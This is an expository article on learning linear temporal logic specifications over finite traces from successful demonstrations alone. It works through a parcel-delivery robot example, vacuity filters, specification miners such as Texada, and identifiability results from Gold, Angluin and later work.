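# Ambiguity and identifiability when temporal specifications are learned from successful demonstrations

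## The learning problem and a worked example

Specification learning uses recorded runs of a system to infer a formal statement of which runs are acceptable. The system may be a robot, a program, or a person doing a task that someone wants to automate. The statement is often a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing how facts change over time, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. Engineers use such formulas to verify designs, monitor running systems, and compute plans or controllers that meet a requirement by construction.

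In the narrower case of learning from successful demonstrations, the learner must infer the condition that made the runs successful without seeing any that failed. Many formulas are true of any given set of successful runs, but they differ on which other runs would count as successes.

### Why people learn specifications, and why failures are scarce

Someone has to supply a temporal formula before it can be used. In their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) call supplying specifications a major bottleneck, since people mostly write them by hand, which is tedious and error-prone. Experts make these errors too. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked 29 researchers who already knew some LTL to turn short English sentences into formulas, and 28% of the answers were wrong. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions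 in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, put similar questions to people at a symposium on the finite-trace version of the logic. About a third of the formulas the participants wrote for sentences such as "Red is on exactly once" were wrong.

Language models can now do part of this translation. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 1,475 formulas, each in four English wordings. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, produced an equivalent formula 69% of the time when the prompt included a few examples, and success fell as the target formula grew more complex. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on fifteen requirements from real software documents. The models' average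 first-try success rate ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, depending on the requirement. Newer models will presumably do better. But a model needs a sentence to translate, and people who can recognize a good execution cannot always say what makes it good. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) starts from this kind of user, who can judge an execution but cannot write the formula.

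Demonstrations are the natural thing to learn from in that situation. Inverse reinforcement learning uses them to infer a numerical reward that the demonstrator's behaviour would maximise, rather than a formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, argue against this for tasks with a temporal structure. In their example, a robot on a grid must reach a charging tile without touching lava. The reward they inferred led an optimal agent safely to a charger, but when they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward, the best-scoring path ran through the lava. If the learner had instead found the right yes-or-no condition, it would forbid lava on both grids.

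Failed runs would help identify the specification, but they are hard to collect. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, give the examples of medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting a failure could mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian. They add that an observer of a black-box system can extract only the executions the system produces. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), a paper on teaching robots their safety limits, notes that a robot usually runs within its safe region, so runs that leave the region are difficult to collect. People demonstrating a task also tend to discard failed attempts, so even the failures that happen go unrecorded.

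### Traces and temporal formulas

An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one moment of a run. The running example is a delivery robot with three propositions: p (the robot picks up the parcel), d (it delivers the parcel) and w (it stands on a wet floor). A trace is a run written as a sequence of steps, where each step is the set of propositions true at that moment. In the trace ({p}, ∅, {d}), the robot picks up the parcel at the first step, none of the three propositions is true at the second, and the robot delivers the parcel at the third. Traces here are finite and have at least one step. Steps are numbered from 0, and the last step of a trace π has the index *last*.

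LTL over finite traces goes by the name LTLf. Its formulas combine propositions with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if–then), and with temporal operators. The notation π, i ⊨ φ means that the formula φ holds at step i of π, and a trace satisfies φ if φ holds at step 0. A proposition holds at a step if it belongs to that step's set. For the temporal operators, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give these clauses:

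- **X φ** ("next"): there is a next step, and φ holds at it. Formally, i < *last* and π, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- **φ U ψ** ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that. Formally, for some j with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, π, j ⊨ ψ, and π, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.
- **F φ** ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step. It abbreviates true U φ.
- **G φ** ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step until the trace ends. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

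It is easy to overlook that F includes the current step. A robot that picks up and delivers in a single step, giving the trace ({p, d}), therefore satisfies F(p ∧ F d). Roy and Huang describe a service robot whose user rejects such a run, so their target formula needs an X to require delivery at a later step. It is also easy to overlook that φ U ψ is false if ψ never holds, however long φ does. When Greenman and colleagues had eleven students explain their reasoning aloud, nine of them at some point missed the requirement that ψ eventually hold while translating formulas into English.

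Finite traces also change what some formulas mean. Since X φ requires a next step, ¬X true holds only at the last step, so we can use it to specify where a run ends. For example, G(d → ¬X true) means that nothing follows a delivery. Over infinite traces, where a next step always exists, the same formula would forbid delivery. De Giacomo and Vardi also note that G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often over infinite traces, but only that φ holds at the last step over finite ones.

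### Stating the problem

The language of a formula φ, written L(φ), is the set of all traces that satisfy it. Two formulas with the same language, such as G ¬w and ¬F w, are equivalent and count as the same answer for the learner. If L(φ) is a proper subset of L(ψ), then φ is stricter than ψ, and ψ is weaker than φ. Many pairs of formulas are not comparable in this way, because each is satisfied by some trace that violates the other.

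Positive examples are traces known to satisfy the intended specification, and negative examples are traces known to violate it. A formula is consistent with a set P of positive examples and a set N of negative examples if it is true of every trace in P and false of every trace in N. In learning from successes alone, N is empty. The demonstrator has in mind a formula φ\* from some class Φ. The learner receives Φ and a finite set P of traces that all satisfy φ\*, and should return a formula equivalent to φ\*.

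This statement assumes that every demonstration succeeds and is recorded accurately. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allow the demonstrator to fail sometimes, and look for the most probable specification given the traces and the dynamics of the environment. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty sensors. It counts a formula as fitting an observed positive trace if the formula is true of at least one trace that differs from the observed one by no more than a fixed number of changed propositions. Both relaxations tend to enlarge the set of candidate specifications, but the ambiguity studied here is present even when the data are perfect.

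Consistency with the examples does not determine a unique formula. Neider and Roy observe that even with negative examples, a learner can always build a consistent formula by spelling out where each positive trace first differs from each negative one, but that such a formula generalises poorly. Without negative examples there is an even simpler solution, the formula `true`, which every trace satisfies. Both they and Roy et al. therefore call learning from positive examples alone ill-posed. Outside temporal logic, *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) likewise calls learning safety constraints ill-posed, because many sets of constraints can describe the same expert runs.

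Researchers usually bound the class Φ by formula size, which they count in two ways. Neider and Roy count distinct subformulas, so (p U G q) ∨ X(G q) has size six, with the repeated G q counted once. Roy and Huang count syntax-tree nodes, which would give eight for the same formula. They treat a negated proposition such as ¬w as a single leaf.

### The parcel example

Suppose that the intended task is F(p ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬w: at some point pick up the parcel and deliver it, and never stand on a wet floor. The demonstrator shows three runs:

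- (∅, {p}, ∅, {d})
- ({p}, ∅, {d})
- (∅, ∅, {p}, {d})

Each run contains one pickup and one later delivery, which is the last step, and w never occurs. These facts are enough to check a list of formulas by hand.

The formula true fits trivially. F d fits because every run contains a delivery, and F(p ∧ F d) fits because the delivery comes after the pickup. G(p → F d) fits because a delivery follows the pickup in all three runs, and p is false at every other step. G ¬w fits because w never occurs. The formula ¬d U p fits because a pickup occurs and no delivery comes before it. In the second run the pickup is at step 0, so there are no earlier steps to check. The intended formula fits because it joins two formulas already shown to fit. G(d → ¬X true) fits because the only step with a delivery is the last one, where ¬X true holds.

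So eight formulas with different meanings are all consistent with the demonstrations. The table gives a reading of each formula, its size in syntax-tree nodes by Roy and Huang's count, and whether it is true of each of three new traces.

| Formula | Reading | Size | ({p}, ∅) | ({d}, ∅) | ({p}, {w}, {d}, {p}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | any run will do | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| F d | a delivery happens | 2 | no | yes | yes |
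| F(p ∧ F d) | a pickup happens, with a delivery then or later | 5 | no | no | yes |
| G(p → F d) | every pickup has a delivery then or later | 5 | no | yes | no |
| G ¬w | the floor underfoot is never wet | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| ¬d U p | a pickup happens, and no delivery precedes it | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| F(p ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬w | the intended task | 8 | no | no | no |
| G(d → ¬X true) | nothing follows a delivery | 6 | yes | no | no |

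The intended formula is stricter than F(p ∧ F d), which is stricter than F d, which is stricter than true. The intended formula is also stricter than G ¬w, which is stricter than true. The other three, G(p → F d), ¬d U p and G(d → ¬X true), are stricter than true but not comparable with anything else on the list, including one another. The intended formula does not imply G(p → F d) because it requires only one pickup with a delivery after it, so a robot that then picks up a second parcel and keeps it still satisfies the intended formula.

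The three new traces separate all eight formulas, since no two rows of the table have the same pattern of answers. A teacher who labelled these three runs would therefore identify the intended formula on this list. But all three labels would be "no", because the parcel never arrives in the first run, the robot never picks up a parcel in the second, and the robot crosses a wet floor in the third. A demonstrator who shows only successes will not supply any of these runs.

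More successful demonstrations would rule out some of the alternatives to the intended formula. In the run ({d}, {p}, {d}, {p}), the robot starts with a parcel on board, delivers it, picks up and delivers a second, and ends by picking up a third. This run satisfies the intended formula but violates G(p → F d), ¬d U p and G(d → ¬X true), so demonstrating it once would rule out all three. The formulas true, F d, F(p ∧ F d) and G ¬w would remain. They are weaker than the intended formula, so every possible success satisfies them, and no number of further demonstrations can rule them out. That requires a preference rule, and the obvious one, choosing the shortest consistent formula, returns the formula true.

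These eight formulas are also a very small sample of those that fit the demonstrations. If φ is consistent with the demonstrations, then so is φ ∨ ψ for any ψ, so without a size limit infinitely many formulas fit. Even with a limit, the number can be large. Roy and Huang, whose targets had at most seven nodes, report runs with as many as 5.1 million candidate formulas.

The ambiguity has several sources. A formula can fit the demonstrations because it is true of every trace, or because the condition that triggers its requirement never arises in them. It can also be weaker than the intended formula, in which case no successful run can contradict it. Two formulas can differ only on traces that the environment never produces. For example, if the robot can deliver only a parcel that it has picked up during the run, F d and F(p ∧ F d) agree on every trace that can occur. The demonstrations can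 share an incidental feature, such as recordings that always stop at the delivery, which the learner may mistake for a requirement. The language can also describe the data itself, so a long formula can spell out the three parcel runs step by step and be false of every other run.

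## Formulas that fit because they demand nothing

Four of the eight formulas that fit the parcel runs are also true of a robot that never moves. In the idle run (∅, ∅, ∅), the robot stands on a dry floor for three steps, which satisfies the formulas true, G ¬w, G(p → F d) and G(d → ¬X true). The formula true allows any behavior, and G ¬w allows any behavior that keeps the robot off wet floors. The robot can satisfy G(p → F d) by never touching a parcel, and G(d → ¬X true) by never delivering one.

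The other four formulas require some action. The formula ¬d U p requires the robot to pick up a parcel but not to deliver it. F d requires a delivery, but the robot may have had the parcel from the start. F(p ∧ F d) requires a pickup followed by a delivery. These three formulas allow the robot to cross wet floors on the way, which the intended formula forbids.

### Tautologies, guaranteed formulas and untriggered rules

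A tautology is a formula that is true of every trace. The simplest example is the constant true, but some tautologies look like rules. G(p → F p), where p means a pickup, appears to require another pickup after each one. It is true of every trace because F includes the current step, so each pickup meets the requirement by itself. F ¬X true means that the trace has a last step, as every finite trace does.

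A formula that is not a tautology can also be true of everything the robot is able to do. In a building with no wet floors, the robot cannot violate G ¬w, although the trace ({w}) would. The formula is equivalent to true relative to that building, in Roy and Huang's sense, so satisfying it there gives no evidence about the robot's goal.

The robot can violate G(p → F d) by picking up a parcel and never delivering it. The idle run satisfies the formula only because its trigger, a pickup, never occurs, which is known as vacuous satisfaction. Whether a formula is satisfied vacuously depends on the trace as well as the formula. The run ({p}, ∅, {d}) satisfies the same formula because a delivery follows the pickup.

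Because w never occurs in the parcel demonstrations, they vacuously satisfy every formula of the form G(w → ψ). So both G(w → F d) and G(w → ¬F d) fit, although the first requires a robot on a wet floor to make a delivery then or later and the second forbids it.

### Why a search for the shortest formula returns true

A positive example rules out formulas that are too strict, because they are false of it. Ruling out formulas that are too weak requires negative examples, which those formulas are wrongly true of. Without negative examples, the formula `true` can never be ruled out, and no formula is shorter.

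Neider and Roy describe a standard way to find the smallest temporal formula consistent with the examples. For each size n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program writes a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some temporal formula of size n is consistent with the examples. It passes this to a solver and stops at the first n for which there is a solution. A single negative example rules out the formula *true*, which every trace satisfies. With successes alone, the search stops at n = 1 and can return *true* whatever the demonstrations were. Roy and colleagues point out that learning finite automata has the same problem, since a one-state automaton can accept every trace.

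Leaving the constant true out of the language doesn't help much. The grammar that Roy and Huang enumerate has no constants and starts from propositions and their negations. Its shortest formulas that fit the parcel runs are ¬w and ¬d, with one node each. Both concern only step 0, where ¬w requires a dry floor and ¬d requires that no delivery take place, so the idle robot satisfies both.

Removing every tautology wouldn't solve the problem either, because ¬w and ¬d would still be at the top of the list. Some methods for removing tautologies also depend on negative examples. Neider and Roy describe a program that finds tautologies and contradictions by checking each formula on positive and negative examples in turn. The check detects tautologies because they are true of the negative examples, so it cannot work without any. Roy and Huang's enumerator discards formulas such as p ∨ ¬p by their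 form, but this rule misses G(p → F p). A logical test needs no examples, because a formula is a tautology exactly when no trace satisfies its negation.

### The replacement test for vacuity

Model checking automatically verifies whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. A formula can pass even though part of it has no effect on the result. Purandare and Somenzi point out in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that such a pass often signals a problem in the model, its environment or the formula itself.

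Under Beer and colleagues' original definition, a formula φ that holds in a system holds vacuously in its subformula ψ if φ still holds no matter which formula replaces ψ. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) extended the method to a more expressive logic and checked whether every subformula affects the result.

There are infinitely many formulas x to try, but if ψ occurs only once in φ, one replacement is enough. If ψ is under an even number of negations, counting the left side of an arrow as one negation, then making ψ true at more steps cannot make a true φ false. The strictest test is therefore to replace ψ with the constant false. If φ still holds, it holds under every other replacement. If ψ is under an odd number of negations, the strictest test is to replace it with the constant true.

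The test also works on single traces. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification* (2016) uses this kind of vacuity to find recorded runs that satisfy a requirement without exercising it. Suppose φ is G(p → F d) and the trace is ({d}, ∅), in which the robot delivers a parcel without picking one up. φ holds because p is never true. Replacing F d by false gives G(p → false), which is equivalent to G ¬p and also holds on this trace. So φ holds vacuously in F d, and would have held even without the delivery.

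The same replacement gives a different result on the demonstration ({p}, ∅, {d}). G ¬p fails at step 0, so the delivery matters. The trigger p does not. Because p is to the left of the arrow, we test it by replacing it with true, which gives G F d. This formula holds on all three demonstrations because each ends with a delivery. φ is therefore vacuous on the demonstrations if every subformula has to matter, but not if it is enough that a pickup occurs and a delivery follows.

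Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for formulas that hold and could be made stricter without failing. So when a learner's formula fits vacuously, a stricter formula also fits, but it is not necessarily a better guess. On the run ({d}, ∅), the stricter formula is G ¬p, which would forbid the robot from ever picking up parcels. A learner that always chose the strictest formula within a size limit could therefore infer a badly wrong specification from such a run.

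Some formulas contain a part that never affects whether a trace satisfies them. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* treats this as a defect of the formula itself, independent of any system. For example, F d ∨ F(p ∧ F d) requires only a delivery, d. The second half implies the first, so we can replace the second half with false without changing the formula's meaning.

A rule may go untriggered because of the environment or because of the agent's choice. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) separates the two causes for agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward. The agent in the main example crosses a grid under the specification F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset). Two eight-move paths reach the goal without entering a hole and earn the same reward. The first passes through a square labelled *act* and later through one labelled *reset*,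 while the second avoids *act*. Replacing *reset* with false turns the last rule into G ¬act, which fails on the first path and holds on the second.

Bacchiani's vacuity score is the probability that the rule had no effect, given that the agent succeeded. To account for vacuity that the environment forces, Bacchiani subtracts the lowest score any policy could have while still succeeding with a chosen probability. In the grid example, the environment does not force vacuity because the path through *act* is available. But an observer who sees only the path that avoids *act* has no evidence of the reset rule. That path fits both the reset rule and G(act → G ¬reset), which forbids a reset after *act*, equally well.

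### Support, confidence and required triggers

Specification miners extract rules from logs, usually of software or business processes, and vacuous rules can easily outnumber the useful ones in their output. *General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) introduced one such miner, Texada. The user supplies a template such as G(x → X F y), "x is always followed by y". Texada then tries the events in the log as x and y and returns the combinations that hold.

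Lemieux and colleagues show why counting the steps at which a rule's inner condition is true fails to measure the evidence for the rule. On a four-step trace with no x, the condition x → X F y is true at every step, so the rule gets a support of 4. It gets the same support on a trace with three x events and a final y.

Texada therefore tries to count only the steps that could have violated the rule. Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, call the number of such steps the support potential. The support is the number of these steps at which no violation occurs, and confidence is support divided by support potential. For "x is always followed by y", the support potential is the number of x events. Applied to the parcel robot, with p as x and d as y, the two ways of counting give:

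| Trace | Steps where p → X F d is true | Support potential | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ({p}, {p}, {p}, {d}) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ({p}, {d}, {p}, {p}) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| (∅, ∅, ∅, ∅) | 4 | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

By default, Texada requires a confidence of 1 but no minimum support, so it also returns rules that were never triggered. Users can exclude these vacuous rules with an option that raises the minimum support to 1. The method in *Mining Quantified Temporal Rules* (2016) returns every rule whose support and confidence exceed thresholds that the user sets.

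A confidence threshold below 1 is useful when the log contains errors. It doesn't help in choosing among formulas that fit perfect demonstrations, because every such formula has a confidence of 1 if it was triggered at all. These formulas have to be filtered by support instead.

Business process miners often use Declare, a language of rule templates defined in LTLf. Its response template can express that a patient who eats must later have their glucose measured. Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues, in *On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log*, distinguish traces that activate such a rule and obey it from traces that never activate it. A miner can filter out the latter by accepting G(eat → F measure) only on traces where F eat also holds.

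Other rules have no obvious trigger, and a general test is harder to get right. *Semantical Vacuity Detection in Declarative Process Mining* (Maggi, Montali and colleagues, 2016) shows that the replacement test can give different verdicts on equivalent formulas. Its example is a rule that every a must have a later b, with no other a in between. One version is G(a → X(¬a U b)). Another is G(a → F b) ∧ G(a → X((¬a U b) ∨ G ¬b)), which is equivalent if each step records a single task. The last part of the second version, G ¬b, covers the case where b never happens again, but the first half of the formula already excludes that case. Since G ¬b never matters, the test finds the second version vacuous on every trace that satisfies it. The test finds the first version non-vacuous on some of the same traces.

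Support counts can have the same weakness. G ¬w and G(w → false) are equivalent. A wet floor at any of the demonstrations' eleven steps would violate G ¬w, which suggests a support of 11. If we treat w as the trigger of G(w → false), the support is 0. Lemieux and Beschastnikh warn that Texada only approximates these statistics for many templates, and that the results may not match intuition.

Maggi and colleagues avoid the problem by working from the set of traces that satisfy a rule rather than from its wording, so equivalent formulas always get the same results. After each step, they check whether the rule currently holds and whether any continuation of the run could change that. They use the answers to decide which steps are relevant to the rule. G(p → F d) holds at first but could still be violated. A pickup without a delivery in the same step leaves it violated, but a later delivery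 restores it. In a run without pickups, its status never changes.

### What the filters miss

A filter that requires rules to be triggered can discard rules that the demonstrator follows. Suppose the robot must leave a wet floor at once, G(w → X ¬w). A careful demonstrator never steps on a wet floor, so the rule is never triggered, and the filter will drop it along with G(w → F d). Rules for recovering from danger are especially likely to be dropped, since good demonstrations tend to avoid the danger.

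Filters also keep rules that are far too weak. Lemieux and Beschastnikh ran Texada on a log of a stack, a data structure in which a program stores objects with a "push" and removes them with a "pop". The log contained 654 pushes and 402 pops, so many objects probably stayed on the stack. Texada still reported that every push is followed by a pop. The rule was correct and not vacuous, but one pop satisfies it for all the pushes before it. Likewise, a robot that picks up three parcels and then delivers one satisfies G(p → F d).

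In the parcel example, requiring a trigger and removing tautologies eliminates G(w → F d) and true, but leaves the other seven formulas in the original list. F d passes the replacement test because replacing d with false makes the formula fail on every demonstration. The test examines only the parts a formula has, so it cannot detect that F d omits pickups and wet floors. Further demonstrations cannot rule out F d either, because it is weaker than the intended formula. The subset principle in learning theory addresses this difficulty by having the learner prefer stricter hypotheses.

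## What can be identified from successes alone

In a 1967 paper, E. Mark Gold studied what a learner could work out about a language from correct sentences alone. Children hear many grammatical sentences but rarely hear an ungrammatical one labelled as a mistake, and Gold wanted a precise model of learning under those conditions. The paper treats a language as a set of strings, and a trace is a string of steps, so the results also cover temporal formulas.

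### Identification in the limit

Gold's model starts with a class of possible languages. A teacher picks one of them, L, and presents an endless sequence of examples, called a text for L. Every example belongs to L, and every member of L appears at least once, in any order and with any repetitions. After each example, the learner guesses a language. It identifies L in the limit if, on every text for L, its guesses eventually reach L and never change again. The learner can make any finite number of wrong guesses first, and nobody tells it when it is right. It identifies the class if it identifies every language in the class.

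The class of all finite languages is easy to learn from positive examples alone. As Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) explain in their survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, the learner can always guess exactly the set of examples seen so far. Once every member of the language has appeared, that guess is correct and stays correct.

Gold proved that adding a single infinite language makes the class impossible to identify. To see why, let L∞ be an infinite language with members t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and suppose that some learner identifies L∞ and every finite language. We can then build a text for L∞ on which the learner fails:

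1. Show t₁ over and over. Continued forever, this would be a text for {t₁}, so the learner must at some point guess {t₁}. Stop when it does.
2. Show t₂ over and over. Since t₁ has already appeared, the whole sequence, continued forever, would be a text for {t₁, t₂}. The learner must at some point guess {t₁, t₂}. Stop when it does.
3. Do the same with t₃, t₄ and every later member in turn.

The resulting sequence contains every member of L∞ and nothing else, so it is a text for L∞. But the learner guesses {t₁}, then {t₁, t₂}, then {t₁, t₂, t₃}, and so on, and never settles on one language. It therefore fails to identify L∞, which contradicts the assumption.

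The proof makes no assumption about the learner's memory, computing power or biases, so the theorem applies to every learner. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) corrects several writers who thought it applied only to unbiased learners, or that it showed some languages are too complex to learn. The theorem is about classes of languages, not single languages. A learner can identify any single language by always guessing it. An infinite class is also easy to learn if no two of its languages share a member, because the first example determines the language. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class contain one another.

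### Why the theorem covers LTLf

LTLf can describe any single trace exactly. With the three propositions of the parcel example, this formula is true of ({p}, ∅, {d}) and of no other trace:

p ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬w ∧ X(¬p ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬w ∧ X(¬p ∧ d ∧ ¬w ∧ ¬X true))

LTLf formulas that each describe one trace can be joined with ∨ to describe any finite set of traces. LTLf can therefore express every finite language, and it can also express infinite ones, such as the language of F d. No learner can identify every language in such a class from successes alone. Roy and colleagues reach the same conclusion for LTLf and for finite automata.

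The theorem still applies if we exclude formulas that list traces one by one, which nobody would intend. Johnson's version of the proof needs only an endlessly growing chain of languages and their union, and ordinary requirements can form such a chain. For example, let Dₙ be the formula d ∨ X d ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ d, which requires a delivery by step n. Each deadline is stricter than the next, and every trace that satisfies F d meets some deadline. So no learner can identify both F d and all the deadlines. A teacher can always wait until the learner guesses a deadline and then show a later delivery.

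### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes can be identified from successes alone. Her condition concerns guesses that are weaker than the target, because no success can contradict them. Any other wrong guess excludes some member of the target, and that member will eventually appear as an example.

A tell-tale set for L is a finite set T of members of L such that no stricter language in the class contains all of T. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the target is a stricter language. By Angluin's theorem, a class is identifiable in the limit if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale set and some procedure can list the members of each set, though the procedure need not indicate when a list is complete.

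Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, proves both directions. First, if a learner identifies L, some finite sequence of members of L must bring its guess to L and keep it there, whichever members of L come next. Otherwise a teacher could keep inserting members that change the guess while also presenting the rest of L, and the learner would never settle. The members of that sequence form a tell-tale set, because if a stricter language in the class contained them all, a text for that language could begin with the same sequence, and the learner would be stuck on L.

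For the other direction, the learner uses a numbered list of the languages. After each example, it guesses the first language that contains every example so far and for which every tell-tale element the procedure has listed so far has appeared among the examples. The target eventually meets both conditions. If an earlier, different language also met them forever, it would contain the whole target, and the target would contain that language's tell-tale set. The target would then be a stricter language containing that set, which is impossible by the definition of a tell-tale set.

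If the class contains only deadlines, any trace whose first delivery is at step n is a tell-tale for Dₙ, because it misses every earlier deadline. If F d is added to the class, F d has no tell-tale set. Given any finite set of traces that satisfy F d, let n be the step of the latest first delivery among them. Every trace in the set then also satisfies Dₙ.

Even with failures included, no finite set of labelled traces separates F d from every deadline, as ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) note in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*. Labels do help in the limit. If every trace eventually appears with its label, the learner can converge on a correct formula by always guessing the first one, in a fixed order, that fits the traces seen so far, because each wrong formula will eventually misclassify a trace. Ten Cate and colleagues also propose *schematic examples*, patterns that each stand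 for many traces. If a user marks "any number of empty steps, then a delivery" as acceptable, that one positive example rules out every deadline.

Another option is to let the learner give several answers. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) generalizes Angluin's condition to a learner that outputs a short list and succeeds if the target is on it. For F d and the deadlines, a two-item list of F d and the tightest deadline that fits the demonstrations is enough.

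### The subset principle

Tell-tale sets suggest that a learner should choose a formula that fits the demonstrations only if no stricter formula in the class also fits them. This rule applies the subset principle, which Robert Berwick proposed in 1985 in work on how children acquire syntax. Under that principle, a learner never guesses a language larger than the data require.

When applied to the eight parcel formulas, the principle at first leaves a four-way tie. The intended formula and three others, G(p → F d), ¬d U p and G(d → ¬X true), all fit the three demonstrations, and none of the eight is stricter than any of them. The further success ({d}, {p}, {d}, {p}) rules out the three others, and the principle then selects the intended formula.

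Choosing the strictest formula that fits the demonstrations works badly when the class of formulas is too rich. In full LTLf, that formula lists the demonstrations and forbids everything else. In the class containing F d and the deadlines, it is always a deadline, even if the demonstrator would accept a delivery at any time.

For some classes of languages, there is also no algorithm that can decide whether a stricter language fits. Lange and Zeugmann constructed a class that a computable learner can identify, but only if the learner sometimes guesses a language larger than the target. Lange and colleagues describe how a learner may guess a language after seeing every member of that language's tell-tale set listed so far, and the procedure may then list more members.

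### Formulas up to a fixed size

With finitely many propositions, there are only finitely many formulas up to a given size, and every finite class of languages has tell-tale sets. A tell-tale set for a language L needs at most one trace for each stricter language in the class, chosen so that L contains the trace and the stricter language does not.

The smallest useful case is the class containing only F d and F(p ∧ F d). The one-step trace ({d}) satisfies F d but violates F(p ∧ F d), so it alone forms a tell-tale set for F d. No formula in this class is stricter than F(p ∧ F d), so any one of its traces, such as ({p}, {d}), forms a tell-tale set for it. A learner following the subset principle guesses F(p ∧ F d) until a trace such as ({d}) appears, then switches to F d. It can be certain of its guess only after the switch, because until then the next demonstration might change it.

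A learner that follows the subset principle identifies every finite class in the limit, no matter how it breaks ties. Some example eventually rules out each language that leaves out part of the target. Every remaining language contains the whole target, so the target is the strictest of them.

Larger classes can need more varied demonstrations. Among formulas with up to eight syntax-tree nodes, the three parcel runs are not a tell-tale set for the intended formula, F(p ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬w. They also fit G(¬w ∧ F d) ∧ F p, which also has eight nodes. This second formula is stricter than the intended one because it requires a pickup, dry floors throughout and a delivery at the last step. A success that continues after the last delivery, such as ({p}, {d}, ∅), would rule out the stricter formula.

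Some infinite classes are also identifiable, but small changes can make them unidentifiable. Angluin studied patterns built from letters by concatenation and repetition. If a repeated part must occur at least once, each string fits only finitely many languages in the class, and the class is identifiable. Allowing a repeated part to be absent makes the class unidentifiable once the alphabet has two letters.

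### When demonstrators leave runs out

Identification in the limit depends on a complete text, in which every acceptable trace eventually appears, but people demonstrating a task show the runs they prefer. Suppose a demonstrator would accept any delivery, F d, but always starts with the robot empty. The tell-tale run ({d}) then never appears, so a learner following the subset principle guesses F(p ∧ F d) forever.

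A better learning algorithm would not solve this problem, because the demonstrator's runs could form a complete text for F(p ∧ F d). Any learner that identifies F(p ∧ F d) from complete texts must therefore infer it here too, although the demonstrator meant F d. Telling the two cases apart requires information about how the demonstrator chooses runs.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, study a teacher who shows only an infinite subset C of the target language K. In one example, each language contains every natural number except one. If the missing number is odd and the teacher shows only even numbers, the learner cannot tell which number is missing. Kleinberg and Wei therefore set a weaker goal, in which the learner may intersect finitely many languages and succeeds if the result eventually contains everything in C and nothing outside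 K. They characterize the classes of languages for which this is possible.

By that weaker standard, F(p ∧ F d) is a good answer when the demonstrator meant F d. It accepts all the runs shown, and every run it accepts is a success. A robot that follows it will make unnecessary pickups but will never fail the task.

Producing acceptable runs is also easier than identifying the specification. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for every countable class, a learner can eventually produce only new members of K, even from a partial text. Their method keeps the candidates in a fixed order and discards those that the examples contradict. Starting from the first remaining candidate, it intersects as many as it can while keeping the intersection infinite, then outputs members of that intersection. For a robot, the guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds only after an unknown number of examples, and it assumes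 that the learner can output any string, whereas a building may make the chosen run impossible.

Demonstrators could instead supply more information with each success. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) studies examples with annotations determined by the target language. A learner can then distinguish the target from a stricter language if the two would give some example different annotations. In the parcel task, the demonstrator might mark each step that completes a required part. A mark on the pickup would distinguish F(p ∧ F d) from F d without a failed run or an unusual success.

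### Approximate learning and closure under intersection

A more practical aim is to be right about most of the runs likely to occur. If the demonstrations are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution over successful runs, we can ask how often the learner's formula would reject another success from the same distribution.

Balas Natarajan showed in 1987 that this kind of learning from positive examples depends on closure under intersection. A class is closed under intersection if the traces shared by any two of its languages also form a language in the class. For formulas, this means the class contains an equivalent of φ ∧ ψ whenever it contains φ and ψ. In a finite class like this, the learner can return the intersection of all languages consistent with the demonstrations. The target is one of these languages, so their intersection never accepts a failed run.

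It may still reject some successes, but a short calculation limits how many. Let the class contain N languages. If a language misses more than a share ε of the successes, the chance that it contains m independent demonstrations is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any such language fits all m demonstrations is therefore at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is no more than δ once

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a thousand languages, about 100 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence that the learner's formula rejects at most 10% of successes.

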